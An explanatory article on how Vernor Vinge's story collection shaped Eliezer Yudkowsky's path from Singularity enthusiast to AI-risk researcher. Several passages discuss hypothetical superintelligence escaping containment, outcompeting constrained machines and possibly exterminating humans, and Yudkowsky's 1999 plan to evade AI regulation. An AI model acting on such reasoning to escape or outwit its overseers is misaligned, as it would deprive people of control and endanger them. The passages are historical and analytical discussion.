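# Did reading Vernor Vinge's "True Names" at eleven set Eliezer Yudkowsky's course?

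## What did Vinge write on the page that Yudkowsky remembers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer and researcher who helped found the field of AI risk, the study of how machines more capable than humans might harm people and how to prevent it. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With Nate Soares he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which warns against building superintelligence, a mind much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky has said that a book by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge decided what he would do with his life, and he has traced that decision to the second paragraph of page 47.

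Vinge (1944–2024) was a professor at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. His novels *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End* all won the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction. Outside the genre he is best known for the idea of the Singularity, by which he meant the point at which minds greater than ours exist and our ways of predicting the future stop working.

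### The novella and the collection

Vinge wrote a novella called "True Names" and later used a longer version of that title for a collection of his stories. The passage Yudkowsky cites is in the collection but not in the novella.

In Vinge's 1981 novella "True Names," hackers who call themselves warlocks meet in a shared virtual world. They hide their legal names from one another and from the government, because anyone who learns a warlock's true name can control him. Federal agents learn the true name of one warlock, Mr. Slippery, and force him to hunt a newcomer called the Mailman, who seems to be taking over the world's computer systems. To fight the Mailman, Mr. Slippery and his ally Erythrina draw on computing power from around the world and briefly become something more than human. They win, give up the power, and learn that the Mailman was a security program that the National Security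 Agency had left running by mistake.

Baen Books published the collection *True Names... and Other Dangers* in November 1987. The index of Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, lists it as a 275-page paperback of five stories "plus author's notes". The five include the novella about hackers and "Bookworm, Run!", an early story about a chimpanzee. The passage Yudkowsky remembers is a comment in Vinge's own voice that accompanies "Bookworm, Run!", not the novella.

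Later publishing history has made this mix-up easier. In 2001, two separate books reprinted Vinge's short fiction. A volume of essays about cyberspace included "True Names", while *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* included "Bookworm, Run!" and Vinge's notes but not the novella. Someone who now buys "True Names" to find out what struck Yudkowsky probably won't find it in that book.

### The chimpanzee story and its note

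Vinge was in his last year of high school in 1962 when he set out to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He describes this in his introduction, reproduced in Barnes & Noble's extract from *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*. As a boy he had wanted interstellar empires, artificial intelligence and "effective immortality", and he had concluded that they all depended on intelligence. If technology could raise intelligence, the rest might follow. He chose what he called intelligence amplification, improving an existing mind with hardware, over building a new mind from nothing. He reasoned that memory is only the retrieval of information, which computers can do.

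In his plan, scientists would try the amplifier on chimpanzees before the human hero used it. He described the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull "except for the part about the chimpanzee". So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and put off the one he considered important, with a human hero, until the first had made him famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story and printed it in March 1966.

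The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, lives in a secret complex of tunnels under northern Michigan. His brain works together with an advanced optical computer some distance away, which the researchers have programmed to operate the way his own mind does. To program it, they had to connect it to the machine that stores the government's files, and nobody cut the connection afterwards. In the longer extract from Barnes & Noble, an officer notices that daily requests to the files have risen from about 10¹⁰ bits to 10¹⁴. The total is roughly everything the files contain. Norman now has access to every secret the United States has, and he runs away with a sheet full of adventure books and a portable typewriter.

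A teenage author could manage a character like Norman. His memory is superhuman, but one of the scientists puts his emotional maturity at that of a nine-year-old child, and he would rather read science fiction than study history. When he tries to recall a fact, he gets a flood of technical manuals and has to stop it. Despite his complex knowledge, he wants simple things, which makes him easier for a reader to follow than a grown man in his place would be.

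Yudkowsky connected the idea with this story in a 1996 message to the Extropians list, an email list for people who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Damien Sullivan, posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), quoted him in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* as writing that his "first encounter" with the Singularity was in Vinge's postscript to "Run, Bookworm, Run!" (he got the title slightly wrong). The message was part of a small dispute about which of Vinge's works had introduced the concept, so Yudkowsky had a reason to be exact about the source.

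The note Yudkowsky calls a "postscript" may have been an introduction. Author Wars' *True Names ... and Other Dangers*, a bibliographic entry for the 1987 paperback, lists a short untitled introduction for each story and an afterword only for "Long Shot". Yudkowsky could still be right, because "Bookworm, Run!", the chimpanzee story, comes first in the book and "True Names" second. A cataloguer could take a note printed between them for an introduction to "True Names", while a reader who had just finished "Bookworm, Run!" would take it for a postscript.

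The story's length also supports him. Vinge's own *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993) lists "Bookworm, Run!" at 14,000 words. A paperback page of that kind holds perhaps 300 to 350 words, so the story would take up 40 to 47 pages, and a note printed after it would fall on page 47 or very close to it. This is an inference from the length and order of the stories, but it agrees with what Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The subject of the passage also fits the chimpanzee story much better than the one about hackers.

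### The argument on page 47

Vinge writes there that he tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and reached a point he could not see past. He says writers have the same problem whenever they consider intelligences greater than our own. Once such intelligences exist, he writes, history will have reached a kind of singularity, where "extrapolation breaks down", new models are needed, and the world is beyond our understanding.

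The reasoning starts from ordinary practice in science fiction, where a writer takes an existing technology and extends it. Computers store and retrieve information, so a writer might give a character a computer joined to his brain. For most inventions this works well enough, because the characters who use them are still people, and the author can ask what he would do in their place.

Intelligence is a special case because every other invention comes from it. Unlike a faster aircraft, a better mind changes what gets invented next, and also what its owner finds worth wanting. To write a character with such a mind, the author has to work out the decisions of somebody who thinks better than he does. If he could do that reliably, he would be as clever as the character.

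So far this is a problem of craft, which a novelist might avoid by choosing another hero. Vinge then applies it to the real future. If technology is heading towards greater minds, and those minds will shape what comes after them, then a forecaster has the same problem as the novelist.

He had already given a fuller version of this in a novel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters come out of suspended time to find the Earth empty and try to explain where everybody went. The explanation, given in a speech, begins with forecasts that had looked absurd but had all come true, such as vehicles faster than sound and men on the moon. By 2200 people could increase human intelligence. By the middle of that century they could perhaps achieve any goal that could be stated without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals and striving, "but not what we could understand". The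 speech also contains the phrase about extrapolation and new models, almost exactly as it appears in the 1987 note, and adds that the new models are beyond our intelligence.

The novel also shows how quickly the gap might open. Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) describes two groups of enhanced humans in it. One works out how to distil antimatter directly from the sun and build a time machine. The other, only slightly more intelligent and only two years later, finds such projects boring.

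### Campbell's refusal

According to the usual account of how Vinge came to the idea, he sold the chimpanzee story and then went back to the one about a superhuman person, but Campbell turned it down on the grounds that nobody could write it.

Several later writers describe this incident and agree on its substance. According to Ramshackle Vampire, Vinge tried to publish the story and Campbell's rejection letter read "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In the wiki page *YouCannotWriteThatStory* (2005), Campbell is responding only to a proposal, and he says "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!" Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) takes the incident from the writer Ted Chiang and describes the rejected work as a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!". Campbell's exact words are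 therefore doubtful, as is whether he had a manuscript or only an outline. The refusal itself is credible, since Vinge confirms in his own introduction that he meant to follow the chimpanzee with a human hero.

According to the same wiki page, Campbell may simply have meant that Vinge could not sell that story to him. Vinge took more from the remark than advice about one manuscript, and much of his later fiction works around the obstacle. The characters of *Marooned in Realtime* skip over the crucial years in stasis. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the laws of physics vary across the galaxy and godlike minds can exist only in its outermost region, which leaves room elsewhere for a plot about people.

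### The same idea in 1983 and 1993

Vinge had used the word "singularity" for this before page 47. In his lecture slides, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he traces the idea in print to an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. There he compared the arrival of greater intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a region that physics cannot describe. In the collection's note, he makes the point without the black hole. He writes that extrapolation fails but allows that other models might do better, even if in the novel of the year before he had denied that we could have them.

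Vinge made the claim more strongly at some times than at others. In the 2005 slides, he explained that nothing need become infinite at a singularity, but that the rules change profoundly and what follows is "intrinsically less knowable" than what followed earlier technical advances. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he called events beyond that point "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". This is a much stronger claim, and the wording on page 47 is closer to it than to the 2005 version.

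The essay that made the idea widely known came six years after the collection. Vinge presented *Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and it turned a remark about writing fiction into a forecast. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

1. Engineers build computers that are awake and more intelligent than people.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
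3. Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

The third is the route taken in "Bookworm, Run!". In 1993 Vinge still thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch. He also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

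Vinge drew on the British mathematician I. J. Good to explain how fast the change could come. In 1965 Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This is a separate idea from the Singularity, although people often use the terms interchangeably. It concerns how fast intelligence grows once it can improve itself, whereas the Singularity concerns what ordinary minds can foresee, and greater minds could be beyond our understanding even if they arrived slowly.

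Good had added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, but Vinge did not expect it to be. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not think that locking it up would work. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, and judged that the readers would surely find a way out over some years of their own time. He argued that building strict rules into a machine would make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines that lacked such rules.

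In the 1993 essay, Vinge also gave a warning that is not in the chimpanzee story: the physical extinction of the human race was "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening, given how people treat animals. He believed that no government could stop the Singularity, because every advance in automation gives too great an advantage to whoever has it. Still, he thought people would set the conditions under which it began, though he admitted that, as with the small push that starts an avalanche, it might not be clear which push was the right one.

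## What has Yudkowsky said about the book, and how old was he?

In 1996 and 1998, Yudkowsky wrote about reading the collection, and in 2008 he described what is almost certainly the same moment without naming the book. He did not give his age in any of these accounts, but the dates put him at about sixteen.

### November 1996

In late November 1996 Yudkowsky was seventeen and had lost patience with the Extropians list. *Fortune* had printed an interview with someone who spoke highly of nanotechnology, the proposed technology of building things atom by atom. Members of the list had talked about introducing this person to the group, but nobody had. Yudkowsky wrote in *Nanotechnology* (1996) that the concept of "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to them, so he sent the interviewee a letter himself on 28 November. He said the interview covered the material riches nanotechnology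 might bring but missed the far more powerful technologies for enhancing intelligence.

Two days later he asked the list to criticise his outline for a form letter. He wanted the idea of the Singularity to reach most of the human race as soon as possible, and he wanted to leave out the word "Extropian" unless necessary. In the same message, he traced his first encounter with the idea to Vinge's note on "Bookworm, Run!". Twirlip of Greymist agreed with him about the source, then asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would respond to the campaign.

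Yudkowsky wrote this account about a year after reading the book, sooner than any of his others. It is also the plainest, and he doesn't try to make the encounter sound important, so it is good evidence that he read the book. He didn't mention any change in his life, so it is not evidence of one. The letter of 28 November is slight evidence of a change, since it shows that by seventeen he already ranked intelligence above nanotechnology.

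### The library copy

Yudkowsky gave the fullest account in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998). He posted it on 7 September 1998, four days before his nineteenth birthday and between two and a half and just over three years after he read the book.

Yudkowsky argued that you can recognise a good philosophy by whether it contradicts the person who holds it. He began with Vinge's remark about having wanted interstellar empires as a boy, and compared it with his own early wishes. He had grown up in the 1980s and 1990s with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, the science writer Ed Regis's book about people who hoped to escape death and other human limits. He had wanted to copy his mind into a computer and walk through the worlds of his favourite science fiction and fantasy. He had also wanted to build his own planet, think faster, be free from pain and explore the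 galaxy without dying. He wrote that these dreams had "a shiny cyberspace finish" but were no more imaginative than Vinge's.

Then he happened to take "True Names" out of the library, and his "world was altered". He was shortening the title of the collection, which he had given in full at the head of the post, and he went on to quote the sentence about the singularity from Vinge's note in it. He placed the sentence in the second paragraph of page 47 and said his first thought on reading it was "Yes, he's right" and his second was that he now knew what he would do with the rest of his life. He said he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" within a few months and got large parts of it wrong.

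Yudkowsky quoted two passages from the book at some length in this post, so he probably had a copy or his notes in front of him. If so, he took the page and paragraph numbers from there, and their precision isn't evidence of how well he remembered what he had thought at that point in the book nearly three years before.

The post also resembles a conversion story, in which a larger dream replaces childish ones, and people who tell such stories have a motive to make the turning point sharp. But Yudkowsky was also self-critical. He went on to say that the new dream had been "suspiciously malleable" to his own desires, and that he had needed more time to see this.

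### Ten years later

By 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about his teenage self as a cautionary example. *My Childhood Death Spiral* looks back over about twelve years to explain how he had come to think too highly of intelligence. He calls it a happy death spiral when someone admires an idea so much that each good thing he believes about it makes the next one easier to believe, whether or not it is true. For example, he had come to feel sure that the speed of light would be no obstacle to a superintelligence. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which collects the essay with others, presents the series as an illustration of irrational belief drawn from his own intellectual history.

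In these essays, Yudkowsky refers to his past selves in the third person, with a year attached. Eliezer1995 had read plenty of science fiction and thought everybody, himself included, needed more intelligence. Eliezer1996 then encountered the idea of the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky says this was not "a thunderbolt of revelation", because he "wasn't that much of a drama queen". Once he saw the idea, it was obvious to him that minds smarter than ours would change the future more than any advance in materials could, and he knew at once that he would spend the rest of his life creating the intelligence explosion.

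This account mentions neither Vinge nor the book. It seems to describe the page 47 episode, since the year fits and the decision is the same, down to the phrase about the rest of his life. It would be strange if he had discovered the same idea twice within a few months and made the same resolution both times. The change of term is a weak objection, because Yudkowsky's website still has a section headed "Singularity", with an apology that the word "is obsolete and no longer means what it did".

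Yudkowsky's 1998 and 2008 accounts are easy to reconcile. In 1998 he described a large effect on his life, but the thought he said came first, that Vinge was right, is a calm one. In 2008 he denied only that he had felt something dramatic. A boy who already believed that intelligence mattered more than anything could have read Vinge's sentence, agreed with it and changed his plans without any dramatic feeling.

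His purpose had also changed. In 1998 he was writing as a Singularitarian, someone who works to bring about the Singularity, and the book was where that work had begun. In 2008 he wanted readers to focus on a mistake he later made about the morals of a superintelligence, and a dazzling moment of revelation would have distracted them from it. Both versions include the instant decision, and since he didn't need it for the 2008 lesson, it is probably the most reliable part of what he remembered about his reaction.

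### Interviews and the week of Vinge's death

There is little later evidence. The podcaster Lex Fridman published a long interview with Yudkowsky on 30 March 2023, and Podcast Mentions' *#368* (2023) lists three books that came up in it: Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken*, Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which made nanotechnology widely known, and George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, a work on evolution. None is by Vinge, but he may have been mentioned without a book being listed, so this is weak evidence of anything except that Yudkowsky still remembered Regis's book. Summify's *Great Mambo Chicken & the Transhuman Condition*, a short summary that seems to describe the same conversation, says he read the book in his youth and that it contributed to his hope of a future without death, but gives no age.

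Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) reported that Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, at 79. Under the obituary at File 770, a science fiction news site, one reader commented, "He set my life on the course it took." The reader acknowledged that they might have ended up in the same place eventually, but credited reading "True Names and Other Dangers".

The comment sounds very much like Yudkowsky. It credits the collection with the direction of a whole life. Yudkowsky had also named the collection in 1998, whereas most people who praise Vinge's early work name the novella or one of the novels. The comment appears just before an automatic link from the site's news round-up of 21 March, so its author probably wrote it within a day or so of the news.

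However, the surviving copy of the page has no commenters' names, and no signed copy has turned up. Neither has any signed post about Vinge by Yudkowsky from that month. Many other people might have owed a career to a paperback of Vinge's stories, since he had taught computing for decades and had a large following among programmers. Others in the same thread had learned assembly language in his classes, sat on panels with him or invited him to speak at Google. If Yudkowsky did write the comment, he wrote it about twenty-eight years after reading the book, and the comment doesn't help establish when he read it.

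### Working out his age

Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979, so he turned sixteen in September 1995. According to his 1998 account, he read the book a few months before he published "Staring into the Singularity", so the essay's date shows roughly when he read it.

He supplied it in a message of 21 December 1999 about something else. In *Whose fault are the infinities?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked whether he had been the first to suggest that machine intelligence might actually grow to infinity. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles every two years as long as people do the research. If computers take over the research, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never adds up to more than four years, so in theory an unlimited number of doublings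 fits into four years. Yudkowsky credited Good and Vinge with the idea that greater intelligence would speed up its own improvement, and claimed only the idea of infinite growth as his own. He added that, "for the record", he had published version 1.0 of "Staring into the Singularity" in early 1996.

"Early 1996" and "a few months" are both inexact. If the first means January to April and the second means two to six months, he read the book between July 1995 and the end of February 1996, when he was between a couple of months short of sixteen and not quite sixteen and a half. In the 2008 essay, he wrote that he read it in 1996. If that is also right, he read it in January or February of that year, when he was sixteen.

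All these dates come from Yudkowsky, and he might have got some of them wrong. In 1999 he was claiming to have been first, which gave him a reason to remember an essay as earlier than it was. If he did, he was older when he read Vinge than these dates suggest, but no older than seventeen, because he was already citing Vinge's note on 30 November 1996.

The lower limit is less certain, because only his own word rules out an earlier reading, and his memory for years was imperfect. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) could date his first doubts about technology only to "I think, 1997 or 1998". If he misdated the reading by a year, he was fifteen or seventeen, so sixteen, give or take a year, is a fair estimate from the records. He gave the two indications behind it ten years apart, in pieces where nothing depended on his age.

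### Where "eleven" comes from

Yudkowsky was eleven from 11 September 1990 to 10 September 1991. The collection had been out for nearly three years when he turned eleven, so a library could easily have had it. His own accounts give reason to doubt that he read it then. He called Vinge's note his first encounter with the Singularity, and said that he decided what to do with his life as soon as he read the note and published his essay soon afterwards. If he read the collection at eleven, more than four years, not a few months, passed before "Staring into the Singularity".

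Yudkowsky has written about being eleven, but in connection with things other than the book. In the 2008 essay, he says that at that age he was nearly an atheist and had high scores for a child on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. When he describes deciding to work on the intelligence explosion, he adds that this replaced nanotechnology, which he had thought would be his life's work "when I was eleven years old". He had come to see nanotechnology as one more tool that greater intelligence would produce.

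In *Raised in Technophilia*, from the same series, Yudkowsky also says that he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at nine, and calls it one of his major childhood influences. Pournelle wrote it to counter forecasts that the Earth was running out of resources, and Yudkowsky learned from it that scientists and engineers were on the side of hope. Within a few essays, he gave separate dates for reading this book (age nine), a career plan (age eleven) and the intelligence explosion (1996).

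Regis's book may be part of the explanation. The *'transhumanism' directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website dates the book to 1990, the year Yudkowsky turned eleven. If he read it when it was new, it could have introduced him to nanotechnology at the right time. But he doesn't say in any of these accounts that he read it at eleven, and *Engines of Creation*, published in 1986, could have introduced him to the subject instead.

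Yudkowsky is not known to have said that he read Vinge at eleven. An autobiographical page he wrote in about 2000 might give an age, but no copy has been found. On his website he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. That includes the messages of 1996, 1998 and 1999. His request is a good reason not to hold him to the opinions in those messages, but a much weaker reason to doubt what he wrote about a library book.

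The most likely explanation is that somebody merged two stories. In one, Yudkowsky reads about future technology at eleven and decides to spend his life on nanotechnology. In the other, he reads Vinge at sixteen and decides to spend it on superintelligence instead. The 2008 essay describes these decisions in neighbouring sentences and names no book in either. A reader who already knew about Vinge's book could easily have filled in the title and kept the wrong age. Nobody has traced the mistake to its source, so this remains a guess. Yudkowsky may also have read the novella as a child and the collection later, or he may once have said "eleven" in a talk that left no transcript.

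## How did the book lead to a concern with AI risk?

Vinge's note made Yudkowsky want to bring about the Singularity, and for roughly six years he worked towards building the kind of machine he now warns against. Nothing in the passage on page 47 suggests that anyone should fear it. He became afraid later, as he tried to work out what such a machine would do.

### "As fast as possible"

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the Extropians list on 18 November 1996 that he had published "Staring into the Singularity". He described it as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", which is a stronger version of Vinge's point. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life" that is not in Vinge: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

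Yudkowsky wrote that November as though the page were new, which doesn't quite fit his later claim to have published it in early 1996. If it was new, he read Vinge around the middle of the year, at sixteen or barely seventeen.

*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the essay's opening lines, which contain the argument about ever faster doublings. Yudkowsky returned to that argument in his 1999 message. He kept the essay in circulation for a long time, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) still opened with the question of what happens when AIs do the research.

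In the same message he announced a second page, a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing technology. It was based on what he called Algernon's Law, that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. (If a small change made people cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already.) So in 1996 he had not yet settled on machines and was also interested in improving brains, as Vinge had been when he wrote about the chimpanzee. He mentioned no danger from either route in his summaries of the two pages.

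### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

Yudkowsky's confidence had begun to form before he read the book. He recalled in the 2008 essay on his childhood that his parents used to tell him experience mattered more than intelligence, especially when he questioned their religion. He concluded that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. When somebody later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as a repeat of his parents' argument and dismissed it. He had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about when to cooperate, to a chimpanzee. He was therefore sure that a much greater intelligence would have a much better morality.

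By 1997 he wanted an argument that nobody could escape. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of the 2008 essays, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
2. If it has none, all outcomes are worth the same, so that possibility has no bearing on what to do.
3. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
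4. People have failed to find the meaning, so they should build a superintelligence to find it for them.

Expected utility weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the chance that life has a meaning, and let *D* be the difference in value that building a superintelligence makes if it does. If life has no meaning, building one makes no difference, so the expected gain from building is *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0, or *pD*. However small *p* is, as long as it is above zero, the decision depends only on whether *D* is positive.

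He had an answer for people who said the machine would wipe out humanity. He argued that they meant either that doing so was right or that nothing was right, and that if nothing was right, they had no grounds for objecting.

Looking back, Yudkowsky noticed that the second step works just as well if every outcome is worth 100 instead of zero. He had been treating value as a substance the universe contains in some quantity, when the calculation needs only a ranking of outcomes. His worse mistake was to treat "should" as a force that would move any mind able to work it out, and to assume that this force was the same thing people mean by "right". Without that assumption, killing everyone could be wrong and the machine could do it anyway, a third possibility that his reply to the critics leaves out. In that case *D* can be hugely negative, and the argument gives no reason to build the machine.

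Several habits kept him from seeing his mistake. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he says that he deliberately refused to define intelligence, because he had seen AI researchers define it as something like logical reasoning, build a crude program that did that, and declare victory. The complaint was fair, but without a definition he could believe almost anything about intelligence. When people objected that no one can derive an "ought" from pure logic, he answered that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause. He thought morality, existence and consciousness were all mysteries beyond human reach, which gave him one more reason to build something cleverer. He was good at refuting other people's positions but didn't apply that skill to his own.

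Yudkowsky reconstructed all of this eleven years later, when he had come to find the argument embarrassing, but texts from the time partly support it. In *Ethics and Morality*, Yudkowsky (1997) told the list that his views on the subject were controversial and that he had expressed them there before, "the last time I left". More usefully, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" to the possibility that life is meaningless and that a superintelligence would stop on realising this. He wrote that he didn't worry about it because it "cancels out" when one decides where to put one's effort, which is step two of the argument.

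### Accepting extinction in 1998

In his post of 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky described finding the book in the library and how his hopes had changed since. At first he had been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" (he took the name for superintelligences from Vinge's fiction), and he had assumed this meant he would survive and become one. By 1998 he still believed the Powers would be ethical, but no longer that they would necessarily leave people alive. He thought they might take us apart "for spare atoms" because it was efficient, not because we threatened them.

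Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that he was willing for his service to end in a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race. He reasoned that all earlier generations had died, that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that some generation would eventually have to choose between Singularity and extinction, so there was no reason to put it off. He added that the chances of these outcomes could vary between 0% and 90% without much affecting his dedication.

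The passage is startling from someone now known for warning about this outcome, but it follows from the 1997 argument. If the Powers are right about everything, whatever they do to us is right. He presented the change as a victory over wishful thinking. This was partly true, because he had noticed how well his earlier belief suited him and had accepted that he might not survive. But he still assumed that great intelligence brings great morality.

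Others on the list disputed that premise. In December the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, told him that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. Bostrom was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but said this did not mean it would care. He therefore thought its designers should build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

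Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that the designers might get the values wrong, choose values that conflicted, or define "human" too rigidly. The machine might then keep people alive for billions of years, forbid them to change in any way, and leave them screaming with boredom. He estimated a 1% chance that such constraints would lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He wanted designers to program the AI to look for correct answers instead of giving it particular values, and he thought it would be immoral to make sure that it was kind to humans.

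Yudkowsky already saw, much as he argues today, that people are bad at writing down what they want and that a powerful machine could turn a small error into a catastrophe. But he took this as a reason to specify no values at all, because he believed that correct values existed and the machine could find them. Bostrom's message contained the objection that defeats this belief. Yudkowsky read it, answered it at length and kept his position for another four years.

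### A plan, an institute and Friendly AI

By 1999 Yudkowsky feared human extinction, but the threat he had in mind was nanotechnology. In the essay on his technophile upbringing, he explained that he had started out suspicious of anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits, because such people usually wanted to regulate it to death. The danger of nanotechnology overcame that suspicion. He told a commenter that nuclear weapons had never seemed to him likely to kill everyone, and that he noticed engineered plagues only after he had noticed nanotechnology.

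The new fear made him hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and so prevented the Singularity for good. He thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause, and that the best protection was to create a superintelligence first, by 2010 and if possible by 2005. These dates were deadlines rather than forecasts, based on his guess at how soon the dangerous technologies might arrive.

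The method was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each gain in intelligence lets it make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent. If the gains get smaller each time, the process stalls. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the program's intelligence keeps growing. Max More, a leading figure among the Extropians, doubted that a machine that reached the human level would immediately surpass it, and in *Singularity Analysis* Yudkowsky conceded more than once that More could be right. Yudkowsky guessed that the program would instead get stuck below the human level, before it understood its own architecture, and then pass the human level quickly.

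Much of the plan reads like a business proposal. Volunteers would develop the core software in the open, as they had developed Linux. Companies would pay for it because it helped programmers find bugs, and the resulting industry would improve it. A non-profit "Singularity Institute" would begin with one or two full-time developers and, Yudkowsky hoped, attract Silicon Valley millionaires. He wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade the regulations if they passed, and that the project could move to Australia or even China.

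He and others founded the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in July 2000 to build a seed AI. In a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a private research team would now design it and that an AI industry might not be necessary. The founding was therefore, at the time, another step in the project that began with the library book, though people often treat it as the start of organised work on AI risk.

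Yudkowsky's safety work began as part of that project. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether an AI would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring", and set out a design meant to make it benevolent. He also analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, and how much of the difference its designers could choose. Less than three years earlier, he had told Bostrom that designers shouldn't try to ensure that an AI would be kind. He still meant to build the AI, though, and Friendly AI was a way of doing so.

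### Late 2002

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the real break to late 2002, when, he says, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything. He had no program ready to run, so he thought it would be vain to say he had nearly destroyed the world. But he had intended to build one, which he compares to proposing to build a gun, load it, point it at his own head and pull the trigger.

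He says he saw this because of a new insight into optimisation, by which he means the way a process steers towards some possible outcomes rather than others. The essay only sketches the insight. The outcomes people would want are a tiny fraction of all the possible ones, and a designer who doesn't understand the problem is about as likely to reach one as to win a lottery. On this view, a superintelligence doesn't naturally tend towards goodness, and the designer's good intentions don't help.

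He also asks why noticing the problem of Friendly AI a year or two earlier hadn't stopped him. Part of his answer is that people in his field respected those who had code or were about to write some, and it was humiliating to say "I'm not ready to write code." Mostly, though, he had not believed that failure was possible. He compares himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt, except that he always wore his seat belt and thought the future, rather than himself, was indestructible. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone, he still thought the Singularity couldn't go wrong if humanity lived to see it.

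In practice the change meant that he would not build an AI until he knew the design was safe. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than making a powerful one, so a project that did the safety work first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky had already said in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he used to reason this way. He replied that being the best available project is no protection if even the best one kills everybody.

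The date of Yudkowsky's change of mind comes from his own memory. One commenter quoted a message of his from 9 December 2002, in which he said he would gladly see organisations work on human intelligence enhancement, given at least a hundred million dollars a year, but that too few people cared and computers kept getting faster. The commenter couldn't tell whether he had written it before or after he changed his mind, and the quoted lines don't make this clear. Yudkowsky's website gives the date some indirect support, since he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

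### Would he have got there without the book?

Yudkowsky's testimony is the best evidence that the book mattered. In 1998 he said he knew what he would do with his life as soon as he read the sentence, and his actions fit that account. He published an essay on Vinge's theme within months and was campaigning for the idea by the end of 1996. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he says that by late 2002 he had gone six years without updating, that is, without letting what he learned change his plans. Six years earlier was 1996, and he had no reason to make the dates match, since he wasn't writing about Vinge there.

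But Yudkowsky was already close to Vinge's idea when he read the book. In 1995 he was a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to overcome limits such as death and fixed intelligence. He believed that everyone needed more intelligence and was prepared to spend his life providing it. He had yet to see that greater intelligence would change the future more than nanotechnology would, but he could have found that idea in several places. Good had published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Vinge had asked in the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) whether events could be guided "so that we may survive", and anyone could get the essay from a NASA server or read a version of it in the *Whole Earth Review*. The essay raises the danger that page 47 leaves out. If Yudkowsky had first met the idea in that essay, he might conceivably have started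 to worry sooner, though his reply to Bostrom suggests otherwise.

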